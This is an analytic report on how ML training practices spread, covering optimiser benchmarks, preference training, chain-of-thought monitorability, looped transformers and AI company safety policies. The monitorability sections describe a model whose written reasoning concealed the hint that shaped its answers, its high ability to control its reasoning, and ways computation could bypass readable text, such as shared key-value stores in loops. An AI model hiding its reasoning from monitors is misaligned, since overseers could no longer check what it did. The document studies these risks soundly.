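Wen and colleagues measured speed by the number of tokens needed to reach a given loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens for a loss that Muon reaches with 10 billion, Muon's speed-up is 1.3. They tuned one setting at a time until no change helped, and trained on 20 to 160 tokens per weight. No optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones, including Muon, all work on whole tables of weights, and their speed-up shrank to about 1.1 in the 1.2-billion-weight models. At that size, the speed-up no longer improved benchmark results. After 193 billion tokens, the average score on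 ten tasks was 67.15 percent with AdamW and 66.98 percent with Muon.

From these results, the team predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW for a model with 7 billion weights trained on 20 tokens per weight. That model would be six times larger than any they trained. Moonshot AI evidently judged Muon worthwhile for a far larger model, but a company's choice is weaker evidence than a matched comparison at that size.

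Semenov and colleagues trained 2,900 models and ranked the optimisers differently. AdEMAMix and MARS, which both modify Adam, outperformed Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues had found that Muon beat MARS. Wen's team thinks the main reason for the difference is batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, while Semenov's team did its most extensive tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens. Small batches give noisy gradients, and AdEMAMix and MARS are good at averaging out noise.

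The choice of batch size depended partly on hardware. Wen and colleagues used 128 of Google's TPU chips, which only large batches can use fully, and they believe the other team used one to eight GPUs. By affecting the batch size, a laboratory's chips can influence which optimiser performs best in its tests, even if every optimiser runs on them without difficulty.

A speed-up of 1.1 saves about 9 percent of the training tokens. On a $10 million run, that is roughly $900,000, before subtracting the cost of extra computation. If an unfamiliar optimiser raised the chance of ruining the run by 10 percentage points, it would add $1 million to the expected loss, and a careful manager would keep AdamW. Even without lock-in, such a small advantage would spread slowly. Modest lock-in is therefore enough to explain AdamW's long survival, provided these benchmarks are a good guide to larger models.

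### How tuning favours newcomers and incumbents

Many of the claimed twofold speed-ups came from comparing a new optimiser with a badly tuned AdamW. Several research groups took their AdamW settings from the recipe for OpenAI's GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that tuning just the learning rate in this recipe made a 100-million-weight model train up to twice as fast. A group that tuned its own optimiser but not AdamW could therefore report a twofold speed-up even if its optimiser was no better than a well-tuned AdamW.

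Tuning the learning rate does not always make a comparison between optimisers fair. Sophia's inventors tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their software did not fully shuffle the training text, which lowered the best learning rate for AdamW. With properly shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia in models below half a billion weights. Schlotthauer and colleagues suspect that inventors also have a "familiarity advantage", because they know more about tuning their own optimiser than about tuning anyone else's.

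Reusing AdamW's settings for a new optimiser creates the opposite bias. For example, Wen and colleagues found that Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Lau and Su point out that the rules for carrying settings from small models to large ones also come mainly from work on AdamW.

Published comparisons therefore tend to overstate the gains from new optimisers, while a quick trial inside a company can understate them. That would explain why so many optimisers beat AdamW in papers but so few replaced it in practice. A company that tried one after reading about a twofold gain could reasonably conclude that the claim was false and miss a smaller but real gain.

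The settings in a codebase can also reverse the ranking of two optimisers. Semenov and colleagues compared AdamW and SOAP on a model with 583 million weights, first using settings close to those in a popular codebase and then using their own. SOAP did better with the first settings, but AdamW did better with the second, which had more weight decay, a lower final learning rate and no extra penalty on the model's outputs.

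Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google found a similar problem with network designs in 2021. They rebuilt many proposed changes to the transformer in a single codebase and found that most brought no meaningful improvement. Most of the changes that did help were either minor or had been developed in that same codebase. The team suspected that improvements depend strongly on implementation details. If so, a good idea can fail to spread because it doesn't suit the software around it, even when its code is easy to copy.

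### Did network designs adapt to Adam?

Adam may also benefit from the way researchers choose network designs. In *Understanding Adam and AdamW through Proximal Updates, Scale Freeness and Relaxed Smoothness*, Orabona recalls conjecturing on his blog in December 2020 that Adam might be the best algorithm because "we only keep using neural network architectures where ...". Researchers usually train a new network design with the standard optimiser and drop it if the results are poor. After years of this, the surviving designs would suit Adam even if another optimiser could have trained the rejected ones well.

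In this case selection and lock-in would work together. Researchers would select designs for their performance, but they would test them with Adam because its early success had made it the standard. If another optimiser had become standard first, different designs might have survived and Adam might now look mediocre.

Some indirect evidence comes from Semenov and colleagues, who note that plain gradient methods often match AdamW on image models but do much worse on language models, which now almost always use transformers. The conjecture could explain this, but transformers may simply need a separate step size for each weight. Muon's results count against a strong version of the conjecture. On Meta's Llama 2 design, which researchers developed in the AdamW era, Muon and similar optimisers still trained small models about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW. Adaptation to Adam may have reduced this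 advantage without removing it.

All three benchmarks used designs from the Llama or GPT-2 families, so none can show how much the choice of network helped AdamW. Nobody seems to have run a direct test, which would screen a large set of untried designs twice, once with AdamW and once with Muon. Researchers would then train the designs that passed each screening with both optimisers. If Orabona is right, each group should do best with the optimiser used to screen it.

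Lau and Su instead fit the optimiser to the network. They replaced AdamW for the vocabulary tables and for the routers in mixtures of experts, using a different update rule for each kind of table. This consistently lowered the final loss in models ranging from about 0.6 billion weights to a reduced version of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Their results suggest that Adam could also be replaced in the roles it still has alongside Muon, though they do not claim that such optimisers always do better.

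### Who retested the defaults?

Adam estimates a gradient's typical size by averaging over roughly the last 1 / (1 − β₂) steps, where β₂ is its second decay rate. "Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization" suggested 0.999 (about 1,000 steps). The original transformer used 0.98 (50 steps) in 2017, and GPT-3 used 0.95 (20 steps) in 2020. Many other groups then adopted 0.95.

Semenov and colleagues retested a β₂ of 0.95 on a 124-million-weight model trained on 16.8 billion tokens, and 0.999 gave better results. In one of Wen and colleagues' searches, on a 130-million-weight model, the best AdamW settings included a β₂ of 0.98. Neither result shows that 0.95 is wrong for the largest models, because the best value depends on the length of training and the batch size. Semenov and colleagues had to retune β₂ when they moved to larger batches. Still, a setting that so many groups share ought to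 have better public evidence.

The learning rate at the end of training has a similar history. Developers commonly let it fall to 10 percent of its peak. Semenov and colleagues got clearly better results at 210 million weights by lowering it to 1 percent or less. Schlotthauer and colleagues tuned their optimisers with great care but still used the usual 10 percent. Both settings are single numbers that are easy to change, so habit and the cost of testing at full scale explain their persistence better than lock-in does.

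The standard layer design is also an inherited bundle, combining RMSNorm from 2019, SwiGLU from 2020 and rotary position encoding from 2021. Llama helped make this combination standard from 2023. Older models used LayerNorm, which subtracts the average of a token's numbers before rescaling them. RMSNorm skips the subtraction. Li and colleagues list Llama 4 and Qwen3 among the models that use it. In the feed-forward sublayer, SwiGLU computes two versions of a token's numbers and uses one to control how much of the other passes through. Rotary encoding rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so that attention scores reflect the distance between tokens.

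RMSNorm and gated feed-forward layers such as SwiGLU were among the few changes that helped in the tests by Narang and colleagues, so their later spread looks at least partly like selection. Schlotthauer and colleagues trained models with both GPT-2 and Llama designs. Both versions used rotary encoding, but they differed in normalisation, feed-forward layers and bias terms all at once, so a difference in results cannot be attributed to any one of these.

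Llama's omission of bias terms, which are constants added after a layer multiplies its input by the weights, may be a case of hitchhiking. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, started from Llama's design and tested this choice on a 1.3-billion-weight model trained on 50 billion tokens. The model performed worse without biases, so they kept them. One experiment at one size is not conclusive, but developers who copied Llama's whole layer may have copied a slightly harmful omission along with parts that worked.

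### Choosing changes by noisy tests

Retesting defaults can also introduce new mistakes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies systems that repeatedly propose changes to themselves, score each change on a small test and keep the best one if it appears to be an improvement. The top-scoring change often owes its score to luck as well as merit.

The size of the problem depends on how much the candidates really differ and how noisy their scores are. Let τ be the spread of their true effects and e the spread of the random error in each score. With a fresh test set, the best-scoring candidate's gain over the current version is overstated on average by

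(1 − h²) · κ · √(τ² + e²), where h² = τ² / (τ² + e²)

Here h² is the share of the differences in score that is real, and κ depends on the number of candidates, being 1.03 for four and 1.77 for sixteen. This result is Hu and Tang's first proposition, which assumes that effects and errors follow bell curves.

Suppose τ is 2 points and e is 4, so that h² is 0.2. With four candidates, the winner scores 4.6 points above the average candidate but is truly only 0.9 points better, an overstatement of 3.7 points. With sixteen, the winner is truly 1.6 points better than average, but the overstatement grows to 6.3 points, so trying more changes finds better ones but also overstates their gains by more.

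If most changes are harmful, even the best-scoring candidate may be harmful. Another proposition covers the extreme case, in which every candidate is equally harmful and their scores differ only by chance. Suppose each change lowers performance by 1 point, each round has four candidates, and each score has an independent random error of 4 points. At least one candidate will look like an improvement in 87 percent of rounds. After 20 rounds the system will have lost about 17 points, although every change it adopted was recorded as a gain. Reducing the error to half a point would cut the loss to about 2 points, but would require 64 times as many test items. Adding candidates increases the loss in this case, because it makes it more likely that at least one will look like an improvement by chance.

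If the average effect of a system's changes, μ, is known, the system can require a larger measured gain before accepting a change. When the errors are independent, the best threshold for a single round is −μ·e² / τ². With an average harm of 1 point and the values of τ and e above, the system should reject any measured gain below 4 points.

### How often harmful changes get through

Hu and Tang tested this on Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for classifying questions, sorting bank customers' requests and solving school mathematics problems. They scored each rewrite on 600 items that the system did not use for its decisions. The first rewrite often helped, because the starting instruction was only one sentence long. After that, only 4 to 39 percent of rewrites improved the score, depending on the setting.

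In the main study, which was planned in writing beforehand, systems that chose instructions using 16 test items ended with scores 13 to 20 points above their true accuracy. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Larger tests also led to better instructions for classifying questions, raising the smaller model's true gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but they brought no clear benefit in mathematics.

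The steady decline in the extreme case did not appear. On the banking task, systems with 16 items ended 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, which could be chance, while their own scores rose by 12.5 points. One reason may be that these systems used the same test items in every round. A version that got lucky on them keeps its inflated score, and later versions may fail to beat it, whether they contain real improvements or harmful changes. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in, though it involves no switching cost.

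Stricter rules did not solve the problem. A threshold calibrated on earlier runs produced final results 2.1 points worse than accepting the best score, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Comparing the starting and current versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias in the reported gain, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. This check is therefore more useful for detecting a large false gain than for confirming a small real one.

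### When AI systems run training experiments

Hu and Tang studied instructions, so applying their results to training recipes is an inference. But the same problem arises when developers try many settings and keep the one with the lowest loss, because two runs of an identical recipe can differ by chance. Wen and colleagues guarded against this by accepting a new setting only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. When developers publish no controlled comparison, outsiders can't tell whether a change to the recipe improved the result or the run was lucky.

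AI systems that run experiments can test far more changes than people can. If they run many small tests, more changes that scored well by chance will enter training recipes, and later developers will inherit them. This would favour changes with erratic results over steady ones with the same average effect, because erratic changes are more likely to produce an exceptional score. If the systems instead repeat promising experiments and check the winners on fresh data, they could remove harmful defaults that nobody had time to examine.

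Repeating a test on a small model does not help if the small model is a poor guide to a large one. Nezhurina and colleagues trained models of four sizes on nine datasets. The dataset MixtureVitae ranked near the bottom at 130 million weights but rose into the middle group at 1.7 billion. It caught up almost entirely on two benchmarks that reward text resembling instructions and reasoning. An automated search that used only the smallest model would have discarded MixtureVitae however often it repeated the test.

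If experiments take less compute, AdamW should also become easier to replace. Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026) point out in *Weight Scale Rebalancing* that the best learning rate and weight decay change with a model's design and size, so each new model needs its own search. They tried 30 combinations of the two to tune the ordinary baseline for each small image model. They propose rescaling weights so that developers can fix the settings in advance from the shape of each layer. In language models of up to 1.3 billion weights, this method remained competitive with baselines tuned for each model. In image tests, it also worked with Lion and Muon.

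If methods like this work at full scale, or if AI agents can retune an entire recipe cheaply, developers will no longer need years of shared experience with an optimiser to use it well. Selection and lock-in would then predict different outcomes for AdamW. If AdamW is common mainly because developers have tuned it for years, they should start to replace it even for modest gains. If it stays common in new models after fair trials at full scale, its quality is the better explanation.

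## Safety techniques used in training

A company that switches to a better optimiser keeps the whole saving, but when it pays for a safety technique, much of the benefit goes to other people, such as the would-be victim of a cyberattack that a model refuses to help with. If practices spread by selection, the safety techniques that spread best should be those that also make a model more useful. Training on human preferences did this, and most chat models soon used it. Readable written reasoning is less likely to last, because developers can lose it by accident or give it up for a small gain in efficiency.

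### How preference training works

A pretrained model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions of the same kind. Preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's judgements to make it answer. In the usual version, the model first imitates answers that people have written. People then compare pairs of its own answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices:

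P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model scores answer A 2 points higher than answer B, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 88 percent. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so developers subtract a penalty of β · ln(p / p₀) from the score, where p is the answer's current probability and p₀ is its probability before this stage. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 0.46 points.

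The idea of training AI systems on human preferences came from alignment research, which tries to get these systems to pursue the goals people intend. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot easily put into a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect.

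Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022) and named the result InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Between models of equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. The extra training used less than 2 percent as much compute as GPT-3's pretraining, but OpenAI also paid about 40 people to write and compare answers.

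OpenAI used nearly the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 the following year.

### Did it spread because it was safer?

InstructGPT's safety gains were less consistent than its gains in usefulness. On tasks where the answer should rely only on the prompt, InstructGPT made up information 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but more toxic outputs when the prompt asked for toxicity. Two tests of social bias showed no significant improvement. Raters put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, and OpenAI reversed that order only for the final evaluation. Usefulness therefore probably did more than safety to spread the method.

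People who retrain open models can remove the refusals and keep the usefulness. In 2023, the developer Eric Hartford released WizardLM-Uncensored, which he trained on a set of example conversations from which he had removed refusals and moralising. Refusal training seems to have spread partly because it came with the ability to follow instructions, since at least one developer dropped it once he could separate the two.

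Large companies still train their models to refuse some requests, but they have commercial reasons to do so. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice can drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. An agent that deletes a client's files is both unsafe and a bad product. Fewer techniques than one might think improve safety without also helping the developer, so it is more useful to compare them by how much of the benefit the developer receives.

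Suppose a technique costs a company $2 million, brings it $3 million in sales and saves outsiders $1 million. The company gains from using it. Another technique costs the same and saves outsiders $20 million, but brings in only $500,000. Society would gain far more from the second technique, but the company would lose $1.5 million by using it. Under selection, the second technique spreads only if customers or governments make using it more profitable than not using it, or if engineers cut its cost below $500,000. Under lock-in, it could also last without profit, but only if its share were already above the survival threshold for a costly practice.

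Engineers can sometimes reduce the performance loss that a safety technique causes. Preference training at first made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests, a drop that researchers call an alignment tax. Engineers removed most of the drop by mixing some ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning.

### What joined and replaced the original method

Developers soon replaced parts of the original procedure. For Constitutional AI (2022), Anthropic used a model instead of people to judge which of two answers was less harmful according to written principles. Direct preference optimisation (2023) dropped the reward model and the reinforcement learning, and adjusted the language model directly to favour the answers people preferred. Meta used reinforcement learning for Llama 2 but direct preference optimisation for Llama 3.1 a year later.

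The larger change came with reasoning models, which learn mainly from automatic checks of whether an answer is correct. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) used these checks for mathematics and code but kept preference-based reward models for general requests. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that nearly all the pressure in earlier training came from data that people wrote or judged. That isn't true of training on outcomes, so preference training now shapes a smaller part of what a model learns.

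If training practices spread by lock-in, developers would have stayed with reinforcement learning from human feedback, because they had already built reward models and hired raters. If they spread by selection, developers would keep training on preferences as long as it pleased users, but replace any step that could be done with less work. So far, developers have followed the second pattern. This is only weak evidence against lock-in, because direct preference optimisation can use the same comparisons as the older method and takes less code, so switching was easy.

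### Why developers can read a model's reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. People or other models can read these steps for signs of misconduct. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls chain of thought "purely a capabilities play" that happened to be very good for safety. Like preference training, written reasoning thus spread because it made models more capable.

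Korbak and colleagues explain why a transformer must write out some of its reasoning to solve hard problems. Information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and it can return to the bottom only as a written token. A model with 60 layers can therefore run at most 60 layers in sequence before it must write a token. Pretraining on human text also leads the model to use words with their ordinary meanings. The model may still leave out the reasoning a monitor needs to see.

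Korbak and colleagues describe several ways to lose this:

- Training on outcomes alone may let the reasoning drift away from readable English, because only the final answer earns a reward.
- Developers may reward the reasoning itself, for instance for being short or inoffensive, and so make it a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer.
- Preference training can affect the reasoning indirectly, because the same weights produce the reasoning and the answers that raters like.
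- A new network design may do more of the work without writing.

They also mention a form of selection between training runs. If developers read a model's reasoning to find flaws in a training environment, fix them and train again, they may gradually favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal such flaws, even though no single run rewards this.

Making a model's reasoning readable can require training on the reasoning directly, which some developers try to avoid. An early version of DeepSeek-R1 mixed languages in its reasoning, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, accepting slightly lower performance in exchange for readability.

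Not grading a model's reasoning is also hard to pass on reliably, because someone has to remove the reasoning from each transcript before it goes to an automatic grader, and nothing visibly breaks if they forget. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI accidentally included the reasoning in what graders received during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood, an AI safety organisation, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this did not damage monitoring, though OpenAI still aims to avoid such grading.

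### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra acknowledges that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor is less able to work out what the model did and why. In one kind of test, OpenAI adds a hint to a question, and a second model has to tell from the first model's reasoning whether the hint influenced the answer.

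OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning. Astra sometimes wrote almost nothing, and it often left out the evidence the monitor needed. Comparing reasoning of equal length removed much of the gap, but not all of it. On some health questions, for example, a hint shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave an explanation that seemed independent of the hint.

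Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, cited in the system card, suggest that the tasks models can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. The need to write out reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues described, therefore applies to fewer tasks than before.

Another measure, controllability, is how often a model follows an instruction about its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. High controllability is a warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning might also be able to disguise it. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 percent. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an earlier study in which reinforcement learning reduced controllability more than tenfold.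 Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and "quite confident" that changes to the network design do not explain the rise in controllability. The second statement does not cover the whole decline in monitorability. Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* describes the cause of that decline as unclear and the public evidence as consistent with a significant contribution from the network design.

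If OpenAI is right, its developers continued not to grade reasoning while the practice lost part of its benefit. A survey counting the companies that follow the practice would have shown no change.

### Models that run the same layers several times

A looped transformer passes each token through some of its layers more than once before it generates the next token. Raschka traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The following figures come from his article on looped models and his gallery.

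| Model | Date in 2026 | Distinct layers | Repeated part | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | July | 22 | All 22, twice | 44 |
| NVIDIA's looped 4B model | October | 36 | 20, twice | 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | November | 24 | 12, three times | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 | November | 78 | 28, twice | 106 |

GPT-6 Astra may belong on this list, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, has said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Raschka thinks Astra very likely uses looping, but notes that a model with additional ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's description.

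Looping saves the memory that extra weights would need. It doesn't save computation compared with a conventional model of the same depth, because each pass through a layer takes as much work as the first. Kahn (2026), in a Fortune article on Astra's design, reports that studies found savings of 50 to 90 percent in computing power. *SMELT* (2026), the matched comparison that Raschka describes, held compute per token, the number of weights and the memory for earlier tokens roughly equal, and estimated a much smaller saving of 6.8 to 18 percent in the training compute needed to reach a given loss. Muon saves about as much in the optimiser benchmarks, so even modest lock-in could stop looping from spreading.

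### How much can a model work out between words?

Reusing layers does not stop a model from writing its reasoning. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the difficulty of monitoring a model depends on its total depth, so a model that runs 32 layers twice is no harder to monitor than one that runs 64 layers once. The first model might even be slightly easier to monitor, because reusing weights limits what the network can compute.

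Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, give this idea a precise form. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable step. For an ordinary transformer with full attention, Redwood Research approximates it as

L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the width, n is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets round up. A model with 36 layers, a width of 4,096 and a text of 32,768 tokens has a depth of 36 × 80, or 2,880. Running every layer twice doubles this to 5,760. Writing thousands of tokens of reasoning hardly changes the depth, because each written token is a readable step. But if the model fed its final list of numbers back into the first layer 1,000 times without writing, the depth would be 2.88 million.

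By this measure, the looped models of 2026 are much closer to ordinary transformers than to models that reason without text. GLM-5.4's loop increases the number of layer runs by 36 percent. Still, Redwood estimates that even doubling depth would equal years of ordinary growth. Changes made for efficiency can also reduce depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than dense models.

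The measure shows how much a model could compute without writing. It doesn't account for most of what happens in later training, so a model could have a low depth even if its reasoning had become gibberish that a monitor couldn't understand.

A loop can also get around the limit if its passes share stored keys and values, because the first pass at a new token may then be able to read what the second pass stored at an earlier one. Information can then go through the loop again at every token without appearing in the text, and the depth grows with the length of the answer. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the store between passes, which halved the memory but made the model worse, so they released a version with separate stores. In GLM-5.4, as Raschka describes it, the second pass reads keys and values from the first, which does not get around the limit. How passes share keys and values deserves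 more attention than the number of loops, since saving memory gives developers a reason to keep trying to share them.

### What the measurements show about looping

Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), the company behind GLM-5.4, has published the most direct figures. Inc. Russia reports that the model used 10 to 14 percent fewer reasoning tokens on several benchmarks in the company's own tests, because part of the computation moved from text into the loops. If the baseline was the same 78 layers run once, the model still performed about 17 to 22 percent more layer runs per problem. Z.ai also trained the model further when it added the loop, so looping may not explain the whole reduction in tokens.

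Ordinary growth in model size also shortens reasoning. Raschka notes that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80 percent more tokens than the larger Sol for similar performance. He thinks shorter reasoning may simply mean fewer mistakes and less backtracking.

*Full-Bandwidth Transformer* (2026) tested a design in which the model's final state at one token feeds directly into the computation for the next. In a base model with 1 billion weights, this shortened the reasoning on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. The effect disappeared after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They did not compare the design with a model that simply had more layers.

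These experiments give some reason to think that looping reduces the amount of written reasoning, but none tested whether the remaining text is less informative to a monitor. To test this properly, researchers would train a looped and an ordinary model with equal depth and compute, give both the same reinforcement learning, and then measure monitorability. OpenAI has published datasets and code for such measurements, so other groups could run this test.

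Other designs that compute outside written text can also be readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning, but warns that different training could change this.

Inspecting a looped model's internal states is not yet a reliable substitute for reading written reasoning. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained simple detectors on the internal states of a looped model with 2.3 million weights, using a task where the input sometimes leaked the reward. The detectors worked perfectly at every depth, but so did detectors that used only the input, so the results don't show what the model computed in its loops.

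### Will developers keep reasoning readable?

Under selection, developers should keep written reasoning for as long as it improves results, and move computation out of the text whenever that takes less compute. Under lock-in, they should be more resistant to that change, because monitors and much of the software for reinforcement learning work with written tokens. OpenAI has added to the investment in monitors by monitoring all of Astra's external use that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. The continued use of written reasoning fits both accounts.

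GLM-5.4 is a small move in the direction that selection predicts. Lock-in did little to prevent it, because Z.ai could add a loop to an existing model and still produce ordinary tokens. Z.ai also plans a larger model with greater depth. Replacing written reasoning altogether would disrupt far more software, so lock-in should be a stronger barrier to that change, though this prediction can't be tested with the models in the table.

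Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 less than three months after the reports about Astra. This timing does not show that Z.ai copied OpenAI, because Nanbeige had released a looped model before those reports.

Selection and lock-in are both less likely to preserve the practice of leaving reasoning ungraded. Grading could quickly produce shorter or tidier reasoning, while the harm to monitoring might go unnoticed for several generations of models. Lock-in does little to prevent the change because a developer can start grading without rebuilding anything expensive. Both accounts therefore predict that the practice will erode unless developers measure the harm to monitoring. OpenAI's lapses fit that prediction, but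 its decision to keep the policy does not.

Losses in the readability of reasoning are becoming easier to measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a standard prompt that lets any capable language model rate whether reasoning is legible and covers the steps needed for the answer. If developers checked these scores as routinely as they check accuracy, readable reasoning would gain an advantage within their companies. But a developer who rewarded high scores during training would again be training on the reasoning.

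## Safety commitments of AI companies

Publishing a safety policy is among the easiest practices for an AI company to copy. A company can read a rival's policy online and publish its own within weeks, without new chips, kernels or training runs. Most leading AI developers have published one since 2023. Following a policy takes far more resources than writing one, so policies can spread much faster than the conduct they describe.

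### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, had introduced the idea the same year. Under the policy, Anthropic sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to give people with basic technical training significant help in making a biological weapon. If a model reaches a threshold, Anthropic must strengthen its protection against theft and misuse before developing or deploying the model further.

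In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks where necessary. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Four more companies later made the same promise, and by December 2025 twelve of the twenty had published policies. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung had published only narrower documents.

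METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts how many of the twelve policies contain each of nine elements.

| Element | Policies that contain it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Accountability, such as oversight by a board or outsiders | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of the model's weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
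| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that brings out a model's full abilities | 7 |

Statements about accountability and future updates take little effort to write. Safeguards and security are expensive, but they also protect the company from scandal and theft. Halting development mostly just delays the company's work, and fewer companies promise it. This is roughly the pattern that would be expected if commitments spread by selection, though twelve companies are too few to establish it.

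The commitments included in these counts also differ greatly in strength. METR includes xAI among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. One of xAI's conditions requires a model to be dishonest less than half of the time on a test called MASK. NVIDIA counts as having conditions for halting development because its policy mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary".

### Copying the form without the substance

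In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described a third way for practices to spread. To explain why organisations in the same field become so similar, they identified three kinds of pressure. Governments and other powerful bodies can demand a practice. Organisations that don't know what works can copy others that seem successful or respectable. Professionals with the same training bring the same methods to every employer. A practice can spread through any of these pressures without making an organisation better at its work.

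Promises to governments, imitation under uncertainty and professional models probably all contributed to the spread of safety policies. The Seoul signatories promised governments that they would publish frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and the first version of xAI's framework dates from that month. Nobody knew how to manage the risks of models that did not yet exist, so copying Anthropic or OpenAI was a safe choice. METR's *Published company policies* also offers companies example drafts, which serve as professional models to copy.

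A company might copy another company's safety policy without following it. In a hypothetical case, publishing the policy costs $1 million and brings $5 million in goodwill. Following it fully would cost another $50 million, and outsiders would have a 10 percent chance of noticing if the company didn't. The company then gains by following the policy only if getting caught would cost it more than $500 million.

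*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at the non-profit SaferAI, scores the commitments in twelve AI companies' safety policies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent.

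The largest gap was in governance, where a policy that copied the best promises would score 75 percent but the median was 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have used risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so a lack of known methods cannot explain this gap. Most of the policies did not mention an executive risk officer, and none promised to let outside evaluators report without interference.

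The scores are based on documents, and a company may do more than it writes down. Some of the scoring is also subjective, and young companies would naturally score badly against aviation standards. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which an advocacy group has outside experts grade AI companies, also reports a persistent gap between published frameworks and practice.

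Stelling and colleagues also found that promises had weakened, which a count of adopters would not show. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, but in its August version it said only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at roughly double the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI progress, but in its next version it referred only to "substantially accelerating" progress.

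Some of the strongest promises came from companies outside the leading group. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, scored 90 percent for committing to annual external audits, while Google DeepMind and Meta scored 10 percent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies further from the frontier may face less pressure to carry out their commitments. If so, they can make ambitious promises more easily, and the company with the best written commitments may not be the most careful.

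### Does competition remove costly restraints?

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, gives a general argument for expecting competition to erode safety. The argument is mainly about AI agents, but it begins with the companies and armies that choose them.

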